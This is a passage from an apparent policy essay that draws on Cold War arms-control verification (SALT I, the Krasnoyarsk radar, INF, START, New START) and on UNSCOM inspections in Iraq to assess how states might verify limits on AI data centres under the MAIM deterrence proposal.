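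The Soviets complained that the shelters could amount to deliberate concealment. The Americans answered that they had put them up only because of the weather. That may well have been true, but a satellite could not confirm it, and a crew could have changed missiles unseen under the same shelter. The exception for existing practices did not clearly apply, since the large shelters came into use only after the agreement. Graybeal considered this the only real and legitimate complaint the Soviets had raised.

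In early 1977 the United States reduced the shelters' size by almost half, but the Soviets said the smaller shelters still obstructed the view. In November 1978 they added that the shelters made it harder to tell silos for the single-warhead Minuteman II from those for the Minuteman III, which carried several warheads. The Americans stopped using the shelters in May 1979, and the two sides wrote a ban on such shelters into SALT II. The Soviets removed a large net that the Americans had seen over a test silo in 1977, but maintained that the Interim Agreement did not apply to it.

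Neither side ever had to prove why it had covered a silo, because it could end the dispute by removing the cover, which was easy to do and visible from orbit. An AI agreement could treat a roof over a data centre's cooling equipment the same way. It could not settle a question about what the chips are computing like this, because removing a cover would not let a satellite see the computation.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

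In 1983 American satellites photographed a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in central Siberia. It was hundreds of miles from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. Article VI of the ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country and facing outwards, because one deep inside the country could also help to guide interceptors.

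The Soviets said that the radar was for tracking satellites, which would have made it legal because the two sides had agreed to exempt large radars built to track objects in space. The photographs showed the radar's position and direction, but its legality depended on its purpose. American officials argued that its design and direction suited early warning much better than satellite tracking.

The commission did not resolve the dispute. Everard writes in *Arms Control Discourse* that its role was "heavily downplayed" during Ronald Reagan's first term, when the press reported more and more accusations of Soviet cheating. After his October 1986 summit with Mikhail Gorbachev, Reagan complained in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* that extensive exchanges in the commission and elsewhere had not corrected Soviet violations. In 1987 the Soviets let a group of American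 congressmen visit the unfinished radar. The State Department's later *National Security Decision Directive 313* instructed American delegates to the treaty's third five-year review to seek Soviet agreement to dismantle the radar.

In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and the Soviets later dismantled it. Satellites had found it years before it could have worked, as the limits on radars were meant to ensure. But the admission took another six years and a Soviet leadership that wanted better relations. The radar had also cost far more than a weather shelter, so the Soviets had more to lose by giving way.

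Krasnoyarsk also shows how the treaty's negotiators dealt with radars that could serve two purposes. Photographs could not show what a radar was meant for, so the negotiators restricted where radars could be built and which way they could face. A data centre's location does not indicate its use in this way.

### Vulnerable people and vulnerable projects

The ABM Treaty confined missile defences to one area on each side, so neither government could hope to protect its cities from retaliation. Supporters of stability wanted the retaliatory weapons, unlike the cities, to be able to survive an attack, because a government that expects to lose its missiles has a reason to fire them first.

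Under MAIM, the AI projects themselves would be vulnerable. A photograph of a data centre supports MAIM only if it would help someone to disable the site, whereas a photograph of a silo helped to keep the peace if analysts counted the silo and nobody attacked it. Submarines reassured the superpowers that being photographed would not leave them defenceless. MAIM has no place for an equivalent, because if a state built a hidden backup cluster to protect its AI project, its rivals would see it as a bid for dominance.

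An AI project may resemble a missile defence more than a missile. Missile defences were dangerous because they might have taken away the other side's ability to retaliate, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that superintelligence could do the same. If so, keeping AI projects within reach of sabotage could protect nuclear retaliation, much as the ABM Treaty did. The two dangers are therefore worth comparing, but the remedies differ. The treaty capped defences and gave each side a way to raise doubts about compliance. It did not authorise either side to sabotage the other's radars, and the United States did not attack the Krasnoyarsk radar even though it believed for years that it was illegal. A cap on dangerous AI projects would be a closer counterpart to the treaty.

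The clauses could apply to AI with little change. Two governments could promise not to blind each other's satellites, and not to camouflage large data centres or disguise their heat. Since commercial satellites already photograph many of these sites, the promise would reveal little new. It would help the defence official find data centres and the treaty official notice new ones. A commission like the one in Geneva could deal with unusual sightings, and the governments could set it up before agreeing on any cap.

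Satellites could verify only a limited cap, though, because the number of sites is an even poorer measure of AI capability than the number of launchers was of missile capability. An operator can replace the chips in an existing building with far more powerful ones, just as the Soviets put a larger missile into their existing silos.

MAIM would also need information from inside a rival's networks, which the 1972 rules would not easily cover. A hacker who can see what a data centre is running may also be able to sabotage it, whereas a reconnaissance satellite cannot damage the silo it photographs. If a treaty protected network intrusion as a national technical means, each government could not interfere with its rival's hackers.

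A government under MAIM also could not be as patient as the Americans were under SALT I. In 1973 they saw the Soviets building silos of a new design. Missile silos would have broken the freeze, but the Soviets said these were for launch-control crews. American officials accepted this only in early 1977, after years of discussion and further intelligence. They could wait because, even if the silos were for missiles, American submarines could still retaliate. A government that suspected its rival of starting an intelligence recursion might have only months, and no equivalent protection if the rival succeeded.

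## From satellites to on-site inspection: INF, START and the suspension of New START

While the superpowers were still arguing about the Krasnoyarsk radar, they agreed to let each other's inspectors into their missile bases. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 kept the SALT I promises about satellites and added on-site inspection. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START I) and New START of 2010 extended inspection to long-range weapons. Each treaty set limits that satellites alone could not have checked. Russia's suspension of New START in 2023 also shows how such a system breaks down.

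### A ban on missiles that fit in a shed

The INF Treaty required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres within three years. Satellites could not count these missiles the way they had counted silos under SALT I, because the main Soviet one, the SS-20, travelled on a large truck and spare missiles were kept in storage.

The two governments therefore began by exchanging lists. The treaty text (Reagan Library, 1987) required each to tell the other how many missiles, launchers and support structures it had on 1 November 1987, and at which sites. Each had to update its list every six months and report each missile transfer within 48 hours of completing it. Between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect, inspectors could visit every listed site except the factories. Each side could then make 20 more visits a year for three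 years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Without the lists and visits, neither government could have verified a ban that covered stored missiles, because it would not have known how many the other had to destroy.

Inspectors also watched the missiles being destroyed, recording each one on arrival and keeping its rocket stages in view until the stages had finished burning. The owner could remove the nuclear warhead and guidance equipment beforehand, so the inspectors did not have to see the most secret parts.

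Verifying the INF Treaty's ban on making new missiles required monitors at a factory gate. The Soviets could no longer build the SS-20, but they could still build the SS-25, a long-range missile with a stage that looked much like one of the SS-20's from outside. Satellite images could not show which missile was inside a closed canister leaving the SS-25 assembly plant at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, so the treaty let American monitors live there for up to 13 years and check what came out. Soviet monitors did the same at a former missile plant in Magna, Utah.

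The INF Treaty's ban had no end date, but the right to inspect expired in 2001. Russia later deployed a banned missile, as the nuclear-policy scholar George Perkovich notes in *No Losers*. American intelligence detected it without inspectors, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The old inspection rights might not have helped, because they covered only sites that were or had once been listed.

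### Counting warheads under START I

START I limited the long-range weapons that both countries relied on for deterrence, allowing each side 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. Satellite images can show how many silos a country has, but not whether the missile inside one carries a single warhead or ten.

The negotiators dealt with this through counting rules. According to the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty*, each existing type of missile counted as carrying a fixed number of warheads. A new type counted as carrying at least the largest number its owner had tested on it. Inspectors could examine deployed missiles to confirm that none carried more warheads than it was counted as carrying. Without these inspections, neither side could have checked that the other was keeping to the cap of 6,000 warheads.

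The rules were looser for bombers. Up to 150 American bombers with nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each but could carry as many as 20, so together they could hold 3,000 missiles and count as 1,500. The official total could therefore be well below the number of weapons a country might use. The negotiators accepted a less accurate number in return for a rule that both sides could apply.

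During a test flight, a missile sends measurements back to its makers by radio. SALT I had not ruled out encoding these signals, but START I required both sides to broadcast them unencoded and hand over recordings, with exceptions for at most eleven flights a year. The recordings helped each side check how many warheads a new missile could release. They also helped verify a limit of 3,600 tonnes on throw-weight, the total load that a country's missiles could lift.

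Because mobile ICBMs could move between bases, each one also had a unique identifier, much like a serial number. This let inspectors tell whether they had seen one missile twice or two different missiles. Monitors at factory gates counted new missiles, and inspectors could visit certain other sites to look for secret assembly. Without these measures, each side would have had to take the other's word that it was keeping to the separate limit of 1,100 warheads on mobile ICBMs.

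The system had 16 types of inspection and 152 types of notification, according to the Luxembourg Forum's *Salutary Effect of Openness*. The U.S. Department of State's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* allowed each side to list up to 400 inspectors and 300 factory monitors. A team gave at least 16 hours' notice of its arrival without saying which site it would inspect. For a routine check of declared numbers, it named the site between four and 24 hours after landing. The host then usually had nine hours to take the team there, which left little time to hide a missile.

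The protocol protected the host too. Inspectors could speak to local staff only through escorts, and only the host could use the camera. Inspectors could look inside a container only if it was large enough to hold a missile, which meant that each dimension had to be at least 97 per cent of the missile's. The host could keep smaller containers closed without arousing suspicion. A similar rule would protect very little in a data centre, because even a small box can hold an AI chip.

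### Why both sides handed over a target list

The two governments also exchanged geographic coordinates and diagrams of the sites open to inspection, and agreed not to publish them. The data given to the United States would have made an excellent target list. The exchange went ahead despite the transparency–security trade-off because three things limited the damage to security.

As under SALT I, satellites had already photographed the bases, and submarines at sea stayed hidden. Article XIV also let either side send its submarines, bombers and mobile missiles away from their bases, in any number and for as long as it liked, and suspend inspections and nearly all notifications during the dispersal. A rival that had used inspections to plan an attack might then find the bases half empty.

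One rule did restrict protection by barring each side from having underground facilities that its missile submarines could enter, since satellites can't count submarines inside a tunnel. Unlike the understandings against fortification in the MAIM proposal, this rule left the submarines free to hide at sea.

### New START: fewer rules and a more accurate count

New START lowered the limits and dropped some of the monitoring. The table compares it with START I.

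| | START I (1991) | New START (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 1,600 | 700 |
| Warheads | 6,000 | 1,550 |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed or not | No overall limit | 800 |
| Throw-weight | 3,600 tonnes | No limit |
| Warheads counted on a missile | A fixed number for each type | The number actually loaded |
| Unique identifiers | Mobile ICBMs | All missiles and bombers |
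| Monitors at factory gates | Yes | No |
| Recordings of test flights | Nearly all flights | An equal number from each side, by agreement |

The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) describes the treaty's monitoring as less costly and complex than START I's. Some of the older measures were no longer necessary. New START did not limit throw-weight, so the two sides had less use for recordings of missile tests. It also had no separate limit on mobile missiles, so they had less reason to monitor the factory that made them.

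The warhead count, however, became more demanding. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010) counts the warheads on each missile, although a bomber still counts as one. To check this, inspectors made Type One inspections of missile, submarine and bomber bases. At a missile base, the host told inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose a missile, and the host opened it and let them count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. Type Two inspections were for non-deployed weapons and for sites where the owner had converted or destroyed weapons.

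Each side could make ten Type One and eight Type Two inspections a year. If a country had secretly overloaded one missile in 20, and inspectors checked one randomly chosen missile on each of the ten Type One visits, they would have a 40 per cent chance of finding an overloaded missile within a year and a 79 per cent chance within three. If the country had overloaded one in ten, the chance within a year would be 65 per cent. A small violation might go undetected for some time, but a large one would be risky. Neither side could verify the limit of 1,550 warheads without these visits, because satellite images can't show how many warheads a missile carries.

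### Did habits or politics open the bases?

One explanation for this growth is that each system made the next easier to build. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds that all the strongest nuclear monitoring systems followed weaker ones, and the superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker infers from this that states should build an incomplete system for AI early and fill its gaps when they have the political will.

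One participant in INF inspections told The Moscow Times (2012) that a generation of officers and defence workers on both sides had "grown up together and learned to work together". Another, George Connell, a Marine colonel who was among the first American commanders at Votkinsk, said he kept the greatest respect for the Soviet rocket officers he had worked with. Some provisions also carried over from treaty to treaty. INF, START and New START all repeat the SALT I promise not to interfere with satellites. Under all three, the two sides send notifications through the same Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a pair of offices that the two governments agreed in September 1987 to set up.

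The other explanation is that Mikhail Gorbachev's government made a political decision to allow access. According to *Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2021), the Soviets agreed in principle to intrusive on-site verification at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986. The two sides signed the treaty 14 months later. Perkovich's account suggests that Washington had not expected such a change. In 1981 Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, persuaded Reagan to propose a complete ban on these missiles, partly because appearing to pursue arms control helped to persuade Congress to fund new weapons. Six years later, the Soviets surprised people by accepting the ban.

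The timing suggests that politics, more than habit, led to the first inspections. The two governments had watched each other by satellite under SALT I for 14 years without starting to inspect missile bases. The largest expansion of access came shortly after the commission in Geneva had been at its weakest, having lost influence during Reagan's first term. If habit had been the main cause, access should have expanded more gradually.

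Habit better explains what happened afterwards. The negotiators of START I could draw on three years of INF inspections, and New START reused much of START I. Inspections continued under START I when Russia invaded Georgia in 2008, and under New START after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Self-interest could explain this too, since each side still wanted to know what the other had. Perkovich rejects a strict choice between the two explanations and argues that arms control and political relations reinforce each other. That is plausible, but it would also mean that a decline in either one can weaken the other.

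### The suspension of New START

The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia said it was temporarily exempting its sites from inspection. It complained that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching the United States. In December, Ukrainian drones struck Engels, a base for Russian strategic bombers.

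Vladimir Putin announced the suspension of New START in a speech on 21 February 2023. He said the West was directly involved in Ukraine's attempts to strike Russia's bomber bases and that NATO specialists had helped prepare the drones used in them. He called it absurd that the same countries now wanted to inspect Russian defence sites. His foreign ministry said Russia would stay within the treaty's numerical limits and would still announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

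Washington called the suspension legally invalid. The treaty lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but gives no right to suspend it. It also has no equivalent of START I's Article XIV, which let a worried government temporarily halt inspections without breaking the treaty. The United States said it would observe the limits too, but it withheld its half-yearly data from March 2023. In June it stopped reporting the status and location of its missiles and launchers, stopped sharing test recordings and revoked Russian inspectors' visas.

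Putin's stated reason deserves some scepticism, because Russia had already refused inspections four months before the strikes on Engels. But the strikes gave him a better argument for continuing to refuse. An American inspector at Engels would learn things about the base that could help an attacker, and Washington was arming the country that had attacked it. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, Russia could safely grant less access than before, but counting warheads still required the same amount.

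New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty allowed one extension of at most five years, which the two governments had used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin had offered to observe the numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same, but his offer did not include a return to inspections.

### Did the treaty keep Russian bombers in the open?

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian airfields with drones smuggled nearby in trucks, and said it had hit 41 aircraft. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) gives an estimate of 11 strategic bombers destroyed, based on statements by foreign officials and image analysis.

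Some commentators blamed New START for leaving Russia's bombers exposed. In a post quoted by Asianet Newsable, Michael Flynn, a former American national security adviser, said the aircraft "HAVE to be out in full view" because of nuclear treaty obligations. bne IntelliNews' *START missile treaty exposed Russia's nuclear bombers to Ukrainian drone attack* (2025) makes the same claim. It also wrongly says that Putin and Joe Biden signed the treaty in January 2021. They agreed then to extend it; Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev had signed it in 2010.

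The claim is wrong, because New START allowed Russia to keep its heavy bombers in hangars. Article X bans concealment that impedes verification by satellite, but exempts "the use of environmental shelters for strategic offensive arms", which include heavy bombers. The arms-control expert Pavel Podvig said the same in Meduza's *Untangling Operation 'Spiderweb'* (2025), explaining that a country had to show a bomber in the open only when it wanted to declare that bomber eliminated.

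The mistake may come from Article XII of START I, which let either side ask the other to display the movable bombers at one air base outside. The display had to begin within 12 hours of the request and ended 18 hours after the request. Each side could make seven requests a year for bombers and mobile missiles together, and could name the same air base only twice. A base's bombers therefore had to stand outside for no more than 36 hours a year, apart from extra requests after major exercises and dispersals. START I contained the same exemption for shelters, and New START dropped the displays.

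A shelter built to stop drones might have led to an argument over whether it counted as "environmental". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), hangars also must not hinder the monitoring of bomber numbers. But American inspectors could have entered the bases and counted the aircraft under a roof if Russia had still been admitting them. Russian commanders began discussing shelters after the 2022 attacks on Engels but had built none by June 2025. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the delay mainly to strategic inertia.

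The attack did not depend on treaty data either. Podvig told Meduza that someone on a hill with binoculars could have confirmed that the bombers were there. He also thought the strike did not threaten Russia's ability to retaliate, which relies on its land-based and submarine missiles.

### What carried over, and what failed first

Satellite monitoring did help to support stricter limits. It began as spying on a nuclear rival, SALT I made it lawful, and all three later treaties relied on it. On-site inspection is a less encouraging precedent, because the superpowers agreed to each kind of inspection together with the limit it would verify. They did not open their missile bases for deterrence first and later use the same access to verify a cap. If two governments declared their AI data centres for deterrence alone, they would be starting without an agreed limit.

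After 2023 each side could still photograph the other's silos, submarines in port and bombers, but could no longer inspect a missile to count its warheads. The limit of 1,550 warheads remained in force for three more years without the inspections designed to verify it. In an AI agreement, the equivalent would be no longer knowing what the other side's chips are computing.

The promise to announce missile launches outlasted the inspections. START I had let each side suspend notifications during a dispersal, but not notifications of launches. Announcing launches limited nobody's forces and revealed little that would help an attacker, while an unannounced launch could frighten both sides. Such confidence-building measures may survive a crisis that ends inspections, but they can't replace inspections.

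Russia justified keeping US inspectors out by accusing the United States of helping Ukraine attack its bomber bases. Under MAIM, the state seeking access would itself be threatening to attack the site. Russia still had its missiles to protect it if it lost some bombers, but a government that had put its main AI project in one data centre might have no backup. That government would have a stronger reason than Russia had to refuse inspections, although it might be too weak to keep the inspectors out.

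## UNSCOM in Iraq: inspection access used for intelligence and targeting

Russia shut out American inspectors, citing what their visits might reveal to an attacker. There is evidence that inspections in Iraq in the 1990s did help an attacker. The United States gathered intelligence through the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council had created to rid Iraq of banned weapons. In December 1998 American and British forces bombed many of the organisations that UNSCOM had been investigating.

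### The inspectors' powers and where they came from

Security Council Resolution 687 set the terms of the cease-fire after the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. It required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. Iraq had to declare everything it held, and UNSCOM would check the declarations and then supervise the destruction. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. An oil embargo would stay in place until Iraq complied.

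Resolution 715, from October 1991, added long-term monitoring to stop Iraq from rebuilding its weapons. Inspectors could enter any site, declared or not, without notice, and photograph the country from the air. For two years Iraq refused to recognise the resolution. UNSCOM eventually monitored more than 300 sites, some with cameras. They included breweries and drug factories, because a small plant can make a biological weapon.

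UNSCOM borrowed most of its experts from governments. *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999) reports that more than 7,000 inspectors served over seven years, and RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999) puts the number of countries that helped at more than 40. The Security Council also required governments to give UNSCOM relevant information, and the United States supplied a U-2 spy plane. UNSCOM had no satellites or agents of its own, so it could hardly have avoided relying on governments, but some of them had other reasons for wanting to know about Iraq.

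### What UNSCOM destroyed and what Iraq kept back

By March 1998, inspectors had supervised the destruction of 48 operational long-range missiles, 38,537 filled and empty chemical munitions, and 690 tonnes of chemical agent, according to UNSCOM's list of achievements (1998). They had also destroyed more than 3,000 tonnes of ingredients for chemical weapons and all of Al-Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons plant.

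Iraq had declared the 48 missiles. It had hidden another 85, almost two-thirds of its force, along with all its biological weapons, according to figures from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008). Iraqi officials secretly destroyed many of the hidden weapons in the summer of 1991 and did not admit it until March 1992. They said they had kept no records because they had not expected to have to prove the destruction.

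That decision caused trouble for years. UNSCOM described the consequences in a January 1999 report, which the Slovenian and Dutch ambassadors to the UN circulated (Türk and van Walsum (1999), in *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands*). Inspectors dug up missile and warhead fragments and tried to work out how many missiles and warheads there had been. They also compared Iraq's account with old aerial photographs. Iraq said ten vehicles had carried missile parts to a remote site in July 1991, but the photographs showed more than 100 vehicles there.

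In August 1995 Hussein Kamal, a son-in-law of President Saddam Hussein who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled the country. Iraq then led inspectors to a chicken farm and handed over 150 crates of documents. UNSCOM realised that Iraq had misled it for four years, and it had to revise favourable conclusions it had based on Iraq's declarations. From then on UNSCOM investigated how Iraq was hiding things as well as what it had hidden.

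### From hidden weapons to the president's guards

UNSCOM tried to identify the people who had hidden the weapons, because they would know whether any were left. Photographs from 1991 showed vehicles of the Special Republican Guard moving nuclear equipment out of the IAEA's sight. A major in the Guard had hidden missile parts at a villa outside Baghdad. The manager of the chicken farm said that officers of the Special Security Organization (SSO) had seized the farm about ten days before the inspectors arrived. UNSCOM concluded that the SSO directed the concealment and that the Guard helped carry it out. Both organisations also protected Saddam Hussein.

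In March 1996 UNSCOM began inspecting their sites. Iraq refused entry to several, and long standoffs followed in June and July. While inspectors waited outside, the U-2 photographed vehicles moving at SSO and Guard buildings near the presidential palaces. When inspectors did get in, they regularly found files missing and computers wiped. In the report that Türk and van Walsum circulated, UNSCOM conceded that the friction was "in some ways understandable" because the sites were so sensitive, but said it had no choice but to continue.

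By then inspectors were also listening to Iraqi radio traffic. A Washington Post article of 8 January 1999, reposted by Klevnas in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, gives the history. Scott Ritter, a former American Marine officer on UNSCOM's staff, proposed this in 1995, and Israel supplied equipment. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, approved the eavesdropping in 1996. UNSCOM could not decode what it recorded, so it sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States. The transcripts came back too late to help with an inspection in progress, but they showed how Iraq warned its sites and moved material.

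Iraq's security organisations used the same encrypted frequencies to hide weapons and to guard Saddam Hussein, so anyone listening for information about the weapons also heard communications about his security. Ekéus told members of the Security Council in early 1997 that tracking the weapons might produce information useful for tracking Saddam. He could defend the decision to listen as treaty work, but the listening also produced intelligence that a defence official would want.

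In March 1998, the United States took over the operation with its own equipment. It decided which transcripts UNSCOM received and let only the new chairman, the Australian Richard Butler, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, see them. Some at UNSCOM suspected that Washington was holding material back. American officials arranged a visit to let them look at the raw intercepts, but UNSCOM had no regular way to check whether anything was being withheld.

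Inspectors at an AI company could face a similar overlap. The security staff who would know about a hidden cluster may also protect the model weights, and investigating how they conceal things would show a rival how to get past them.

### The disclosures of 1999

On 6 January 1999, less than three weeks after the bombing ended, the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that UNSCOM had helped the United States eavesdrop on Iraq's leadership. In the Post, Gellman (1999) cited advisers to UN secretary-general Kofi Annan who said Annan had convincing evidence of this. In the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999), Annan's spokesman rejected the advisers' account of what Annan believed.

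Butler denied that UNSCOM had spied for anybody or helped others to do so. State Department spokesman James Rubin said the United States had never worked with anyone at UNSCOM to collect information "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". Lippman and Goshko (1999) pointed out in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* that Rubin's statement did not rule out an operation meant to find weapons that also produced information useful against the regime.

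American officials confirmed such an operation the next day. They said they had given UNSCOM everything relevant to its work and kept the rest, which they called a bonus of little value in their campaign against Saddam Hussein. They blamed Iraq for having the same people hide the weapons and guard the regime, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. Time's *Bugging Saddam* (1999) quotes a White House aide as saying, "The whole purpose of UNSCOM was to spy on Iraq."

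Ekéus and Ritter had both complained earlier that UNSCOM received too little intelligence. In September 1996 Ekéus told the director of the CIA in a memo, quoted by Gellman, that UNSCOM had carried out three collection missions that year and had seen none of the data. Ritter resigned in August 1998 and accused Washington of cutting off intelligence that UNSCOM needed. He also said Washington had pushed Britain and Israel out so that it could control the intercepts. American officials said they had cut off only Ritter, and that the new equipment was safer because inspectors no longer had to carry it.

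In March 1999 the Post reported a second operation, which is harder to defend. Gellman (1999) wrote that American intelligence operatives had installed and maintained the equipment that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to Baghdad, and had secretly set it up to intercept ordinary Iraqi military communications. Those communications had almost nothing to do with banned weapons, and one inspector said UNSCOM had no interest in an Iraqi corps's troop rotations.

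According to the sources in that article, Washington told neither Ekéus nor Butler, though the CIA informed Duelfer, who did not return the reporter's calls. One official explained that the United States did not want its access to depend on a multinational body. Officials had considered the harm that exposure might do to arms control and judged exposure unlikely. But an Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed unusual transmissions and guessed that they came from an American operation. The British intercepted his message and asked Washington about it in May 1997.

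The American government confirmed the first operation, so only its purpose and how the results were used remain in dispute. The evidence for the second comes from classified documents and unnamed officials. Ekéus doubted it, because Iraqi technicians often took the camera stations apart and should have found anything odd. Butler told associates that if it was true, he and Ekéus had been "played for suckers". Rubin would neither confirm nor deny it. A White House spokesman told CBS News, in *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, that everything the United States did was in support of UNSCOM.

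If the second report is right, it weakens an argument for using fixed instruments instead of human inspectors. Iraq had agreed to the cameras and could see where they pointed. The problem was the equipment that transmitted their pictures, which one of the interested governments had built and serviced. Both parties to an AI agreement would have to be able to examine all of any monitoring device, including how it transmits its readings.

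The disclosures badly damaged UNSCOM. The Jamestown Foundation reported that Russia demanded Butler's resignation, and in February he announced that he would not seek another term. Some UN officials also feared for other disarmament work (Crossette, 1999, *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*).

### The targets of Operation Desert Fox

The Desert Fox bombing campaign lasted from 16 to 19 December 1998, after months in which Iraq had first restricted and then stopped inspections. UNSCOM withdrew its staff just before the bombing began. According to an Air University account (2005), the American defence secretary, William Cohen, said the campaign aimed to degrade Iraq's ability to make and use banned weapons, reduce the threat to its neighbours and show the consequences of defying its obligations.

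The list of 100 targets suggests an additional aim. In a Washington Post article, the defence analyst William Arkin counted 49 targets belonging to the regime itself, such as palaces, secret police offices and guard barracks, and only 13 connected with banned weapons or missiles. Another 35 were air defences and three were army bases in the south. The coalition had hit two installations involved in protecting Saddam Hussein in 1991, but in 1998 such installations made up a fifth of the targets, including the headquarters and computer centre of the SSO. American forces also struck the office of Abed Hamid Mahmoud, the presidential secretary, whom UNSCOM's report a month later identified as chairman of the committee that directed the concealment.

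Arkin claims that the folders UNSCOM compiled to inspect particular buildings became the basis for the folders that pilots and missile crews used to attack them. He had the target list and had communicated with almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew about the planning, but he does not name them. The list shows that planners and inspectors were interested in the same organisations, but it cannot show where the planners got their information. The United States had its own satellites, informants and intercepts, and some of the details in UNSCOM's folders may have come from Washington, which had supplied much of what UNSCOM knew.

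Knowledge from inspections probably improved the targeting, though the claim that the folders themselves were transferred rests on one journalist. According to Gellman, a senior American official told reporters in January 1999 that the Americans who served with UNSCOM worked only for UNSCOM while they were there but were debriefed afterwards. Someone who had walked through an SSO building could describe it to a target planner without handing over any UN documents. UNSCOM was also monitoring every suspected missile plant on the list by camera, and its inspectors had catalogued equipment there that Iraq could not replace.

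American forces did not attack any suspected factory for chemical or biological agents. According to the Arms Control Association, Cohen said they avoided some buildings to spare the civilians working in them. Arkin disagrees, saying planners could not identify weapons sites with the certainty that their commander, General Anthony Zinni, required. After seven years of inspections, planners could locate the president's guards but not a working weapons factory, probably because none existed by then.

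The attack also ended Washington's access. Iraq refused to let UNSCOM return, and for almost four years no UN weapons inspectors searched there for chemical, biological or missile programmes. Ritter, who had wanted tougher inspections, said the United States had "killed UNSCOM".

### Why Iraq obstructed the inspections

Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq resisted the most intrusive inspections because they endangered the regime. Citing research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, they report that almost all the obstructed visits were to sensitive regime sites such as palaces and SSO buildings. On tapes that American forces later captured, Saddam Hussein and his officials discuss whether giving inspectors what they wanted would threaten the regime's internal security. They had reason to worry, since the United States was secretly helping the opposition try to overthrow them. The CIA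 had placed people on inspection teams and reportedly used inspections to coordinate with coup plotters. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but a visit would also show how the president's guards protected him.

American leaders mostly assumed that Iraq was obstructing inspectors because it still had weapons to hide, and for the first years they were right. Iraq hid most of its missiles and its whole biological programme, and it maintained a false account until 1995. After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and interviewed Iraqi officials. Coe and Vaynman report that the group found Iraq had no banned weapons left and had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Iraq therefore had no active weapons programme to protect during the worst standoffs, from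 1996 to 1998.

Iraq could still have been hiding documents and expertise for a later restart. In July 1998, inspectors at Iraqi air force headquarters found a record of chemical munitions used in the 1980s war against Iran. Iraqi officials took it from the chief inspector and did not give it to the UN until November 2002. The record indicated that Iraq had dropped about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it had declared, which left those bombs unaccounted for. A record of old bombing raids would not have helped anyone find the president, so fear for his safety does not explain the seizure very well. Officials may have worried that the discrepancy would prolong the embargo.

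The pattern of obstruction could mean that Iraq was mainly protecting the regime or that it was hiding weapons. Britain's Iraq Inquiry cites Butler's count of more than 170 inspections by visiting teams and 700 by resident teams between April and early October 1998, most of which Iraq did not hinder. A government that mainly wanted to protect the regime would admit inspectors to ordinary factories and stop them at the palaces, but so would a government hiding weapons in its palaces. The strongest evidence for Coe and Vaynman's reading is the tapes and the later failure to find weapons. Post-war investigators also suggested that Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to think he might still be armed, an explanation that Coe and Vaynman consider mistaken.

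The two motives probably operated together, with weapons mattering more before 1996 and survival mattering more afterwards. Coe and Vaynman argue that without the transparency–security trade-off, Iraq would have accepted any inspection and the 2003 war would not have happened. That seems too strong, because a government that intended to rearm had a reason to resist permanent and thorough monitoring even if its leaders felt perfectly safe.

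American intelligence agencies concluded in 2002, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. Because Iraq had been so good at hiding things, the agencies did not find the lack of direct evidence reassuring. If a state refused to let a rival inspect its data centres, the rival could make the same mistake, and under MAIM it might respond with sabotage.

### UNMOVIC's safeguards and the inspections of 2002–2003

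In March 1999 a panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim recommended that inspections be at least as intrusive as before, but that UN employees carry them out wherever possible, in place of experts on loan from governments (Springer, *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*). Inspectors were to use their powers only to fulfil the Council's resolutions. In December the Council passed Resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, became its chairman.

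UNMOVIC adopted three main safeguards:

- The UN employed and paid its inspectors, who could not take instructions from their own governments.
- It trained its own experts and recruited them widely. By the end it had a roster of 350 from more than 50 countries, according to UN News' *Iraq*.
- Governments could pass intelligence to UNMOVIC, but it did not trade information from inspections in return. It reported its findings to the Security Council.

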